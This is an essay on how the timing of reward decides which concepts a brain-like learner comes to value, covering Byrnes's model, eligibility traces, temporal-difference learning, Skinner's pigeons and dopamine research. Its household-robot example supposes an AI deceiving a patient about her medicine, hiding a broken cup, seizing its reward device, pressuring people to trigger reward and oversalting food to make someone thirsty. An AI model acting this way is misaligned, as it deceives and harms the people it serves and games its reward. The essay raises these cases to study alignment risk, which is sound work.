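# How the timing of reward decides which thoughts gain value

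## The question, and the parts of a brain-like learner

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a signal called reward. The learner, which may be an animal or a computer program, does something and then receives a reward signal that marks how well things went. It then changes so that it tends to do better next time. Animals learn about food and pain this way, and programs have learned this way to play chess and Go at a very high level.

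A reward amounts to a single number, which indicates how good something was but not what it was. When a child gets a sweet for tidying her room, she tastes the sweet, sees her father's face, hears the radio and perhaps remembers putting the toys away. The reward could make any of these more attractive to her. Credit assignment is the process that determines which thoughts or actions a reward changes. It can go wrong, and Byrnes (2026), in *The technical alignment problem*, gives human superstitions as an example.

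The problem matters in practice to anyone who might build a machine that learns as a brain does. The designers would control the reward, but they could not directly control which of the machine's thoughts it made more valuable, and therefore what the machine came to want.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, approaches the question by dividing the brain into regions that learn their content during life and regions that have it from the start. The first group, the learning subsystem, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which together make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. In his account, its early outputs are close to random, and experience gradually makes them useful. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Evolution fixed its circuits,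 which release hormones, trigger flight from a predator, and send reward when a hungry animal eats.

Two products of the learning subsystem matter here, a world model and a value function. The world model learns by predicting the next sensory input and correcting its mistakes. The value function takes whatever is active in the world model and estimates how good it is.

Genes cannot specify which neurons will come to represent "colleague" or "debt", because those neurons acquire their meaning only through experience. This leaves a gap between the two subsystems. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. An innate circuit has to produce the shame, even though no innate circuit contains the idea of a scientist.

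Byrnes proposes that a set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, connects the learning subsystem to the steering subsystem. He calls them Thought Assessors. Each one receives activity from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for goosebumps or for crying. Inputs that don't improve the prediction lose their influence. One assessor, the value function, predicts how well things are going overall.

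In this picture, the steering subsystem sends a reward at a certain moment, without marking any particular concept as good. The value function then adjusts its connections according to some learning rule. Which concepts gain value depends on that rule and on which concepts were active in the world model, and when.

The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to this hypothesis but calls it "far from validated in its details", and the support it cites is mostly indirect. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its species-specific instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical messenger closely tied to reward, and each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the fly's learning centre. That looks like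 an old and simple version of many assessors under separate supervision. Neither finding establishes how credit is assigned within an assessor.

Some scientists reject the division itself. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes includes in this group most evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, who think that the cortex comes with specialised modules already in place. He counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who would probably endorse most of the division. Even if the evolutionary psychologists are right, much of the credit-assignment question remains, because a cortex born with some concepts would still have to learn others, and reward would still have to change the value of some concepts without changing the rest.

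Byrnes is interested in this question because of brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which nobody has built. He means a system that can figure things out and get things done as people and whole societies can, using the same kinds of algorithm as the brain. Its programmers would write the steering subsystem themselves and could choose any reward function. He guesses that a superintelligent version is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could be sooner or later. He treats large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as a different class of algorithm because he thinks they owe most of their abilities to imitating human text. Many AI researchers expect such models to reach general intelligence without a brain-like design. Asterisk concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

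### What reward changes

Reward and value are easy to confuse. Reward is the signal, fixed by evolution or by a programmer, that something good or bad has just happened. Value is the learned estimate of how good a thought or situation is, which Byrnes calls valence when it attaches to thoughts. Byrnes has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would give him intense feelings, yet the idea of taking it has little appeal to him. People become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it. His world model includes the fact that cocaine causes intense feelings, but his value function has never received the reward that would make the thought of taking it attractive.

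Here, a thought is whatever is active in the world model at a given moment, such as a perception, memory, plan or idea. Thoughts are made of concepts, which are the learned, reusable parts of the world model. "I'll have cake at Anna's on Sunday" combines cake, Anna, eating and a day of the week. That exact thought may occur only once, but the concept of cake will appear in thousands of others. As Byrnes describes, the value function has to judge an unfamiliar thought by its resemblance, piece by piece, to familiar ones. The value a concept gains today will therefore affect the appeal of plans the learner has yet to form.

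The learner learns from prediction error, the difference between what it received, or now expects, and what it expected a moment earlier. Suppose a thought has a value of 0 and a reward of 1 arrives while it is active, so the error is 1. If the learner corrects a tenth of the error each time, the value rises to 0.1. At the next reward the error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. After twenty rewards the value is about 0.88, and further rewards change it little because the learner already expects most of the reward. If the reward doesn't come, the error is negative and the value drops. The error is also positive when the learner finds out that a reward is on its way, before the reward itself arrives. Some dopamine neurons respond much like this error signal.

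The arithmetic is simple because it assumes the point at issue, namely that the learner had one thought and that the correction went to that thought.

Through this correction, reward can change both how good a thought seems when it comes up and how likely it is to come up at all. Computer scientists often divide these two jobs between a critic and an actor. The critic holds the value estimates, and the actor holds the policy, meaning the learner's tendencies to do or think one thing rather than another in a given situation. In Byrnes's model, the value function corresponds to the critic, and the part that generates thoughts corresponds to the actor.

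The actor and the critic constantly influence each other. When a person thinks of going to the gym and then of going to the café instead, the thought with the higher valence tends to stay and lead to action. Over time, the actor also learns to produce thoughts that the critic rates highly. But changing one has different effects from changing the other. If only the actor changes, the learner repeats the rewarded act in the old setting, as a habit, and has no estimate of value to carry over to a new plan. A learner whose critic has changed will favour any plan that contains the valued concept, even one quite unlike anything it has done before. Some experiments are therefore harder to interpret than they look. When an animal repeats what earned it a reward, this is good evidence that its policy has changed, but only indirect evidence that what it repeats has become valuable to it.

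For designers the critic is the greater worry, because an AI that plans will pursue what it values by whatever route it can find.

### A robot and a glass of water

We can use one example to compare the different accounts of credit assignment. A household robot, built as a brain-like learner, hands a person a glass of water. It then has three thoughts, one second apart. The reward comes with the third thought, together with a tone that the robot can hear.

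| Time | Thought active in the robot | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | "She has what she needs" | the intended concept, which the designers want the robot to value |
| 1 s | "She looks pleased" | an adjacent concept, active close in time to the intended one |
| 2 s | "The reward tone is sounding" (reward arrives) | the reward concept, the robot's own idea of the reward or of the event that delivers it |

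The English sentences label patterns of activity in the world model, and the scene is much simpler than any real one. A real robot would also be thinking about the glass, the kitchen and its own moving arm, and its thoughts would overlap. The delay is realistic, though, because a sensor or a human supervisor has to register that the handover went well before the robot can receive any reward, and the robot keeps thinking in the meantime.

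As long as water always leads to a pleased look and the look always leads to a tone, a robot that values any one of these three concepts will fetch the water, so nobody could tell from its behaviour which one it values. The record of past rewards can't settle the question either. Byrnes points out that many different value functions fit the same history of rewards but differ in new situations. One of them is always the value function that favours reward signals, since it fits every possible history. He also compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. If the robot's designers penalise every lie they detect, the two penalties coincide in every case they know about.

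The differences appear once the robot can get the later events without the first one. Suppose the person is ill and needs a medicine she dislikes. A robot that values her having what she needs will bring it and put up with the frown. A robot that values pleased looks has a reason to bring her something sweet instead, or to tell her that she has already taken her dose. It would also have a reason to hide the cup it broke that morning. A robot that values the tone doesn't need her if it can reach the loudspeaker or the device that triggers it. If only a person can trigger the tone, the robot has a reason to put pressure on that person. In Byrnes's version of this worry, an AGI tortures people unless they press its reward button.

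The three concepts could each gain some value, just as most people want to feel good and also care about other things. How much value each one gains would then matter a good deal, and so would which plans the robot can think of. Valuing the tone slightly may do no harm if the robot cannot work out where the tone comes from.

Byrnes calls a change in the robot's value function good if it brings the robot's estimates closer to what the designer intended, and bad if it moves them further away, regardless of how it affects their accuracy at predicting reward. Better prediction alone would not help the designers, because the best predictor of reward in this scene is the tone, which sounds exactly when the reward arrives.

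Which concept gains the value depends on how credit assignment works, and there are three main accounts. The recency account favours the tone, because most of the credit goes to whatever is active when the reward arrives. What was active just before gets a smaller share, because it leaves a fading mark called an eligibility trace. In the second account, temporal-difference learning passes value back along the chain over repeated episodes, from the tone to the pleased look and then to the thought that she has what she needs. In the third, credit goes to whatever the learner infers caused the reward. The order of events then matters less than the robot's understanding of why rewards come, and a robot with a mistaken theory would value the wrong thing however well its designers had timed the signal.

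The designers could try to send the reward at 0 s, before the smile and with no tone, or delay it until much later. Whether any such timing would give value to the thought "she has what she needs", and not to the pleased look or the tone, depends on which of these accounts is true of their learner.

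## The view that credit goes to whatever thought is active, or was active moments before

Byrnes states the recency account as a first approximation: "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." He calls this the obvious rule because an ordinary error-correcting learner will follow it unless someone designs it to do otherwise.

To see why, suppose that the value function works in the simplest possible way. Every concept in the world model has a weight, and the value of a thought is the sum of the weights of its concepts, each multiplied by how active that concept is. When the estimate turns out to be wrong, the learner adjusts each weight by this amount:

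change in weight = learning rate × prediction error × activity

The learning rate is a small number, such as 0.1, that sets how much of an error the learner corrects in each update. The prediction error is the same for every weight, so any difference in how much the weights change comes from the activity of their concepts. An inactive concept contributed nothing to the estimate. Changing its weight would not have improved the estimate, so the rule does not change that weight.

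When the child gets a sweet for tidying her room, the taste and her father's face might be fully active in her mind (an activity of 1) and the radio in the background (0.2), while she isn't thinking about tidying at all (0). If she expected nothing and the reward is 1, the taste and the face each gain 0.1 in value, the radio gains 0.02, and tidying gains nothing, even though it earned her the sweet.

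The rule requires only that each connection register its own activity and receive an error signal that is the same everywhere. The brain doesn't have to work out why the reward came. The rule also predicts superstitions, since a person who wins a prize while thinking about her lucky socks will come to like the socks a little more.

An active thought does not always gain credit. A Thought Assessor can give credit only to concepts that reach it as inputs. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste. Byrnes suggests that the assessor for freezing may receive signals from the brain's hearing areas but not its taste areas. There must also be some error left to correct in the assessor's prediction, which favors whichever concept predicted the reward first.

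### Why attention has to move before the update

Under this rule, a sudden event can give credit to an unrelated thought. Byrnes imagines walking down a street, thinking about last night's television show, when somebody punches him in the back. When the punch lands, the active thought is still the show. If the assessor that predicts pain made its correction at that instant, with an error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the show would gain 0.1 as a predictor of pain and the punch would gain nothing. He would then brace for a blow whenever he thought about the show.

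Byrnes answers that his attention jumps to the pain just before his brain assigns the credit. By then, the thought "somebody punched me" has replaced the show. If the show is still partly active, at 0.2, it gains 0.02. Byrnes accepts that a small stray association like this may form. He also thinks that some credit assignment continues when a person later remembers the event.

He describes a mechanism for the same sequence in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), using the example of a spider that appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift. A circuit in the brainstem detects the spider's shape and movement. It turns the eyes and head towards the spider and forces attention onto what the eyes are seeing, which pushes the daydream out. The assessor then learns from the new thought. As a second safeguard, Byrnes proposes that the assessor's learning rate is zero, or close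 to it, unless the person is attending to what she sees. A daydream can therefore set off an assessor without changing it. He isn't sure how the brain adjusts the learning rate and mentions acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, as one possibility.

In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes reproduces an exchange with an unnamed critic who thought this view wasn't selective enough. The critic argued that when a spider turns up in a dark corner, the cortex also represents the corner, the person standing nearby and the clothes one is wearing, so all of these should become frightening. Byrnes replied that fewer things are active at once than the critic assumed, because attention shifts about ten times a second. The critic then gave the example of a spider landing on an old exercise bike in a basement, where attention would be bound to take in the bike too. The critic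 didn't expect to become afraid of exercise bikes as a result.

Byrnes conceded that his first reply didn't cover this case. He accepted that, under his rule, the assessor does learn something about the bike, but said it learns only a little. The bike, the basement and the lighting each become weak evidence of danger. Their effects add up if the person returns to the same bike in the same basement, but a different bike in a bright gym may produce too little fear to notice. Finding spiders on five bikes in five different places would make the fear of bikes obvious, and a later series of bikes without spiders would weaken it.

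This reply makes the rule difficult to test by everyday observation, since an association too weak to notice looks the same as no association. If the reply is right, the fear should be strongest in the original setting and should grow with repetition across settings. Byrnes says both match his experience, but he also gives a reason to distrust such reports. The cortex can recover its own activity from about half a second earlier, which makes it very hard for people to tell exactly what they were thinking at a given instant. The punch example depends on this kind of fine timing. It shows how a brain could avoid fearing television shows, but an experiment would be needed to show that brains do it this way.

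On Byrnes's account, attention moves to sudden events, which is useful when the event is what the learner ought to learn about, as with a punch or a spider. The household robot's designers want it to value a fact about the person, "she has what she needs", but the reward tone is sudden and loud, and that fact is neither. If the robot's attention worked this way, the tone would tend to displace whatever the robot was thinking, and the thought of the tone would then get the credit.

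Repetition would only partly help. The radio may be playing during one handover and not during the next, so over many handovers it would gain little value and lose some of what it had gained. But the pleased look and the tone come every time, so they would still gain value.

### A wider "right now"

Taken literally, the rule gives the tone all the credit, because the robot's only active thought when the reward arrives is of the tone. The rule would also make most learning impossible, since few rewards arrive at the same instant as whatever earned them. Reinforcement learning researchers use the eligibility trace to deal with this problem.

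The standard textbook version comes from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*. Every weight has its own trace, which starts at zero. At each step of time the old trace shrinks and the current activity tops it up:

new trace = (discount × lambda × old trace) + activity

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less with each step the learner has to wait for it. Lambda, also between 0 and 1, sets how far back credit reaches. Only their product matters for the trace, so one number is enough here: the trace decay, d, which is the fraction of a trace that survives each step. A discount of 0.95 and a lambda of 0.95, for example, give a d of about 0.9. (In full, the textbook rule adds the amount by which the value estimate would change if the weight changed slightly. For the simple value function above, this amount is the activity.)

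The learner then corrects its weights as before, with the trace in place of the activity:

change in weight = learning rate × prediction error × trace

If d is 0, the trace is just the current activity, which gives Byrnes's original rule. He extends the rule for tastes, because nausea can come hours after a bad meal. In the extended rule, credit goes to neurons that recent activity has left in a special state. A learner with traces stores one extra number for each weight and can make a correction at every step, without keeping a record of the past or waiting for the task to end.

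The robot with the glass of water has three thoughts, one second apart, and the reward arrives with the third. This is the robot's first handover, so it expects nothing. Each thought has its own weight and is fully active for one step, and d is 0.5. The first thought leaves a trace of 1, which falls to 0.5 after one second and 0.25 after two. When the reward arrives, the second thought's trace has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and the third thought's trace is 1. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the three thoughts gain 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, or about 14%, 29% and 57% of the total.

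The shares depend heavily on d:

| Trace decay (d) | "She has what she needs" | "She looks pleased" | "The reward tone is sounding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 33% | 37% |

In every row the tone ranks first and the intended concept last. The order would be the same for any d below 1, because a trace can only shrink once the thought has passed. If d were exactly 1, the three would tie.

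The table leaves out everything the robot was thinking before the handover. A high d produces a long trace that credits those thoughts too, so it may not be the best choice for the designers, even though it gives the intended concept almost a third of the credit in the table. Suppose the robot has had one new thought every second for a long time. The thought active at the moment of reward then receives a share of 1 − d, and each earlier thought receives d times the share of the one after it. With a d of 0.1, a thought gets 90% of the credit if the reward arrives on time, 9% if it arrives a second late and 0.9% if it arrives two seconds late. With a d of 0.9, the figures are 10%, 9% and 8%.

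A short trace therefore gives precise credit but requires precise timing. With a long trace, a delay of a second or two hardly matters, but even a perfectly timed reward leaves 90% of the credit on other thoughts. For any fixed delay, one value of d gives the intended concept the most credit. When the reward arrives two seconds late, that value is two-thirds, and the concept gets just under 15%. The pleased look gets 22%, the tone gets 33%, and the remaining 30% goes to whatever the robot was thinking before it handed over the glass.

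Over many handovers, the robot can lose most of the value it has put on those earlier thoughts, because they differ from one occasion to the next. This is an argument for longer traces in a learner that gets plenty of practice. Practice doesn't help the robot separate the three thoughts in the table, because they always occur together and in the same order.

With traces, a concept that the robot keeps in mind for several seconds can also gain more value than one that appears at the moment of reward. The arithmetic so far treats each thought as a single unit, but the first two thoughts both contain the concept of the person. If that concept has its own weight and is fully active at 0 and 1 seconds, its trace at the time of the reward is 0.75 when d is 0.5. When d is 0.9, its trace is 1.71, and it gains more than the tone does. The designers may not want this, because a robot that values the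 person in some general way may still not care whether she has what she needs.

### Thorndike's cats and Skinner's pigeons

Psychologists had this idea long before it was put into equations. Around 1900 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever, and found that they got out faster with practice. His law of effect holds that if satisfaction closely follows an act, the animal becomes more likely to repeat that act in the same situation, even if it doesn't understand why the act worked.

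If closeness in time is all that matters, a reward should strengthen an act even when the act did nothing to produce it. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described an experiment that seemed to confirm this. Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

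Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers counting them agreed perfectly. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, two or three times between feeds. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made brushing movements towards the floor.

Skinner explained this by accident and repetition. A bird does more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared, so it is more likely to be doing the same thing when food next appears, which strengthens the habit again. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. The same loop could operate in a learner's thoughts. A thought that gains value tends to come to mind more often and is then more likely to be active at the next reward, so an early accident could lead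 to a lasting preference for that thought.

Intervals of one minute worked much less well than intervals of 15 seconds. Skinner gave two reasons. A pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied as time passes after a feed, so it is less likely to be doing the same thing at the next feed when the gap is long. A longer gap also gives the bird more time to repeat the act without getting food, which weakens the habit.

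One bird's habit was a sideways hop. After Skinner switched off the clock, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less stopped. The hopping returned when he switched the clock on again. He let the habit die out a second time and restarted the clock, but this time the bird began walking about the cage, and the hop never came back. The same bird had acquired two different habits on the same schedule, as we would expect if chance determines which act becomes a habit.

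More than twenty years passed before anyone examined the birds' behaviour in enough detail to challenge this. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with food every 12 seconds, and also at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Simmelhag watched the birds and recorded when each of 16 kinds of behaviour occurred between feeds.

Soon after a feed, the birds turned in part-circles, flapped their wings, pecked at the floor or sidled along the wall. These interim activities varied from bird to bird and rarely occurred close to the next feed, so food could hardly have strengthened them by accident. Later in the interval, each bird settled into a terminal response, which it usually kept up until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, this began about 6 to 8 seconds after the last feed. In nearly every case, the terminal response was pecking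 at the wall around the food opening. The overall pattern changed little when the birds had to peck a key to get their food.

The way the pecking began is even harder to reconcile with the law of effect. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds that received free food spent more time with their heads in the food opening than on anything else. This was also what they were most often doing when food arrived, so by Skinner's account it should have grown stronger. Instead it abruptly disappeared, and pecking took its place almost at full strength. One bird made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions, and it had never pecked before then.

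Staddon and Simmelhag compare this with the learning that the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal for food much as it responds to food. Pigeons peck at food, so if they can tell from the time since the last feed that food is near, they may peck because they expect it. Staddon and Simmelhag also cite experiments that support this explanation, in which pigeons start to peck a key if it simply lights up for a few seconds before each feed. The pigeons keep pecking even when a peck turns off the light and cancels the food, whereas an animal that repeated only behavior that reward had followed would stop.

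This explanation has gaps too, which Staddon and Simmelhag acknowledge. It doesn't explain why the birds pecked at the wall, and one bird's terminal response was to keep its head in the opening until the schedule changed. They also accept that the procedure sometimes produces long-lasting habits other than pecking. Some of Skinner's more colourful rituals may have been interim activities, which can be more striking than the terminal response. His hopping bird doesn't fit this, because it hopped faster and faster until the food came. Staddon and Simmelhag propose that the situation, including the expectation of food, calls up a range of suitable behaviour, and that reward then eliminates some of it.

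Skinner kept to his view in the later book *Upon Further Reflection*, where he wrote that he had repeated the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. *Predictable Peckers*, a letter to the psychology magazine Observer, calls his explanation incorrect because closeness in time is not sufficient for learning and because what the birds do close to feeding is not peculiar to each bird. The detailed records support the critics on the second point. Skinner described his birds' rituals, whereas Simmelhag recorded what each bird was doing in every second between feeds.

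The pigeon results count less against the recency account of value than against Skinner's account of behaviour. His claim that reward strengthens whatever act it happens to follow failed, but that claim concerns the actor. The birds may still have learned to value whatever was active in their minds just before the food, such as the sight of the wall around the opening, while an innate circuit produced the pecks. Skinner noticed that almost all his birds directed their rituals at some feature of the cage. But the experiment can't show that recency was the reason the birds valued what came just before the food, because it also reliably predicted the food.

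## The view that value passes back from later thoughts to earlier ones

Skinner's pigeons may have valued the wall around the food opening because the sight of it predicted food. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the standard account of how a learner comes to value things for what they predict.

A chess player who carelessly loses her queen can tell that she made a mistake before the game ends. Her position looks far worse than it did a moment ago, so she can immediately lower her estimate of her last move. She is using one estimate to correct another, which computer scientists call bootstrapping.

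A TD learner does this at every step. When a new thought replaces an old one, the learner calculates how wrong its estimate of the old thought was:

TD error = reward + (discount × value of the next thought) − value of the current thought

As before, the learning rate sets what fraction of that error it corrects.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) point out in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that without this shortcut, an animal would have to wait for all its future rewards and remember in the meantime which weights to change. The TD error is available one step after the prediction.

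### The glass of water, one handover at a time

The household robot again has three thoughts, one second apart, and a reward of 1 arrives with the third. Suppose it has no eligibility traces, a learning rate of 0.5 and no discount. All three thoughts start with a value of 0, and nothing of value follows the reward.

On the first handover, the robot goes from thinking "she has what she needs" to thinking "she looks pleased". There is no reward yet and the next thought is worth 0, so the error is 0. The error is also 0 when the thought of the tone replaces "she looks pleased". Then the reward arrives, the error is 1, and the value of the thought of the tone rises to 0.5, while the other two thoughts stay at 0.

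On the second handover, the pleased look leads to the tone, which is now worth 0.5. The error is 0.5, so the look rises to 0.25, although no reward came while the robot was thinking about the look. The tone rises to 0.75. On the third handover, "she has what she needs" rises to 0.125 because the look it leads to now has some value for the first time.

| After handover | "She has what she needs" | "She looks pleased" | "The reward tone is sounding" |
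|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| In the end | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This account is more encouraging for the designers than the recency account, because the intended concept ends up with as much value as the tone, even though it lags behind on every handover. A delay between the intended concept and the reward slows learning but need not stop it. In this example, the first thought gets halfway to its final value on the fifth handover. With ten thoughts in the chain, it would get there on the 19th, and with sixty, on the 119th. A lower learning rate also slows learning. At a rate of 0.1, the first of the three thoughts needs 27 handovers to get halfway.

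With a discount, some of the value lost to delay is never recovered. If each step multiplies the value by 0.9, the three thoughts settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The differences are small here, but the first thought in a chain of sixty would settle at about 0.002, however often the robot practised. A discount also makes the robot mildly prefer the later links. If it can set off the tone directly, that plan is worth 1, while handing over the water is worth 0.81.

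Every link in the chain becomes valuable, which is a drawback for the designers. Suppose that the fully trained robot, with no discount, sees the person smile at a joke. "She looks pleased" comes up on its own, with a value of 1, and the robot has a reason to tell more jokes. If no reward follows, the error is −1 and the thought's value drops to 0.5. After two more unrewarded smiles, it is 0.125. But the value falls only if the reward fails to come. If the sensor that triggers the reward responds to smiles, the joke earns a reward too, and the thought keeps its value, whatever the designers intended.

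Value also passes back to thoughts that come before the intended concept. If the robot usually notices that the person is thirsty before it fetches the water, then the thought "she is thirsty" also gains value, because reward tends to follow it. A robot that picked its plans by value alone might oversalt her dinner to make her thirsty. Experience wouldn't correct this, since her thirst does lead to another handover and another reward.

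### Where traces fit in

The pure chain has no traces, but most TD learners can use them. A number in the trace formula, lambda, sets how far back credit reaches. When lambda is 0, only the current thought's value changes, so value moves back one link at a time. When lambda is 1 and there is no discount, the reward directly corrects the value of every thought that led up to it.

If lambda is 0.5 in the water example, the three thoughts have traces of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 at the first reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, they gain 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The intended concept gains as much value from one handover as it did from three without a trace. If lambda is 1, all three thoughts rise to 0.5 at the first reward.

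In this simple case, lambda affects only the speed of learning. All three values end at 1 at any setting, because the thoughts always come in the same order and each has its own weight. The very unequal shares that traces produce on the first handover therefore even out with practice. They matter most for a learner that gets few rewards or whose designers stop training early.

### Dopamine as a TD error

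Much of the interest in TD learning comes from its resemblance to the activity of dopamine neurons. Schultz and colleagues reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and it got a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst came when the light went on, and the juice no longer produced one. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at exactly the time the juice should have come, more than a second after the light and with no other signal in between. Each of these responses occurred in 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons.

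The formula gives the same pattern. After training, the light raises the value from about 0 to 1, so the error is 1. The error is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if the juice arrives and −1 if it doesn't. Timing also matters, since juice that came half a second earlier or later than the monkey expected brought the burst back.

Schultz and colleagues also simulated a learner that received one cue at step 10, another at step 20 and a reward at step 60. With training, the error moved to the first cue. They predicted that a monkey trained with two lights in sequence would respond only to the first, and that leaving out the second would produce a dip when it normally appeared. On this view, a robot used to handovers would register a missing smile as a loss before the reward was due.

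As rats learn a sequence of actions, the dopamine response can move back as far as the signal that starts each session. In one experiment, this signal was a light coming on and a lever sliding into the box, at an unpredictable time about 20 minutes after the rat had been put there. According to *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation*, the dopamine response to this signal was minimal early in training and largest in the last session.

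These results establish where the response starts and ends, but a learner could get from one point to the other in two ways. With long traces, the reward can give credit to the light directly. Without them, both value and the error have to pass back through the moments in between. On the robot's first handover, the whole error falls on the tone. On the third, the largest error falls on the pleased look, and by the fifth it falls on "she has what she needs". If dopamine neurons learned this way, recordings made during training should show the burst moving gradually to earlier moments.

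Pan and colleagues (2005) recorded from dopamine cells in rats and found that the cells began to respond to a cue while they were still responding to the reward. In a temporal-difference (TD) model without eligibility traces, the response to the reward fades before the response to the cue appears. Their model matched the recordings only when they gave it long-lasting traces and a low learning rate.

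Researchers observed the dopamine burst moving gradually backwards when they gave it more time to do so. In *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) trained seven mice that had never done such a task. A mouse smelled an odour for one second, waited two seconds and got a drop of water, while an optical fibre measured dopamine in its ventral striatum, a region that receives many dopamine signals. Early in training, dopamine was higher near the end of the wait than near the start. Over many trials, the peak moved towards the odour in all seven mice, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average, or one second in about 250 trials.

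The researchers then switched the odours for mice that already knew the task, so that a previously meaningless odour now predicted water. The peak again moved earlier, and did so faster than before. Licking, the most obvious source of false signals, didn't shift in the same way. Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, reported the shift in both dopamine cell activity and dopamine release.

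This doesn't contradict the evidence for traces. The model that produced the moving bump in the 2020 simulations included traces, and the bump was very small. The slow fluorescent sensors helped make it visible by adding up small signals over time. When the simulated learner learned only from the final outcome, without bootstrapping, no bump appeared, even through a slow sensor. Amo and colleagues suggest that heavily trained animals may use a different lambda or recognise the kind of situation they are in, and that value could then jump straight to the cue. The most natural reading is that the brain uses both traces and bootstrapping, in proportions that change with training.

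In mice described in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the response to an expected reward fell within a single session, but the response to the odour took weeks to grow. The time value takes to pass back from the reward to the odour might explain some of that gap, but it is hard to see how it could explain weeks, especially as the mice had learned to lick in anticipation long before.

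### A circuit that takes differences

A resemblance between two signals doesn't show how the brain produces one of them. To investigate the mechanism, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, replaced natural reward with a pulse of light that triggered dopamine release. Mice smelled an odour, and on 75% of trials the pulse, matched to the effect of a drop of water, then activated dopamine fibres in part of the ventral striatum. Over training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when the pulse didn't come. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water, but they show that a burst of dopamine can itself start this learning.

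The odour also came to excite D1 neurons in the striatum, whose activity resembled a value estimate. So the team stimulated these cells directly in untrained mice, using seven patterns. Dopamine neurons fired faster when the stimulation began and slower than normal when it stopped. When the stimulation rose gradually and then ended suddenly, they showed a small response followed by a large dip. The dopamine neurons were responding to changes in the input, as the TD formula requires.

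During long, steady stimulation, the dopamine neurons settled slightly below their normal rate. A discount would have this effect. If the value stays at 1 and each second multiplies future value by 0.53, the learner keeps getting a little less than it expected. Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount of 0.53 per second from the size of such effects, and they cite earlier estimates of 0.56 and about 0.9. In a robot with a discount of 0.53, the three thoughts would settle at 0.28, 0.53 and 1, so the intended concept would lose almost three quarters of its value over a two-second delay.

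The experiment isolated one circuit, but an animal normally uses many others as well. In The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, outside researchers questioned how well the findings would apply to mice in natural settings. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw also noted that nobody knows how the brain decides what a reward is worth.

A similar backward shift also occurs in the hippocampus, which in Byrnes's scheme belongs to the part of the brain that learns. *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, published by Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues in January 2026, reports recordings from mice that spent weeks learning a memory task on a touchscreen. Of the 225 reward-responsive cells the team followed, 47 (21%) came to respond earlier and earlier, compared with the 5% expected by chance. More than half of the 47 ended up responding to the choice on the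 screen or the run to the reward port. A TD model reproduced the shift. If a robot's world model changed like this, a designer who had identified its reward concept might later find the same units responding to the pleased look.

Other results suggest that dopamine does more than signal TD errors. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023), rats searched for rewards in a maze that kept changing, and the dopamine signal at each place reflected its value. Value spread gradually along the paths the rat had taken, as TD learning predicts, but values also changed throughout the maze, apparently because the rat had worked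 out what a new reward meant for places it hadn't just visited. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, mice learned more from each reward the longer they had waited since the last one, which fits a rival account in which the learner looks back from a reward to what came before it.

### Byrnes's version, and how cake makes plans attractive

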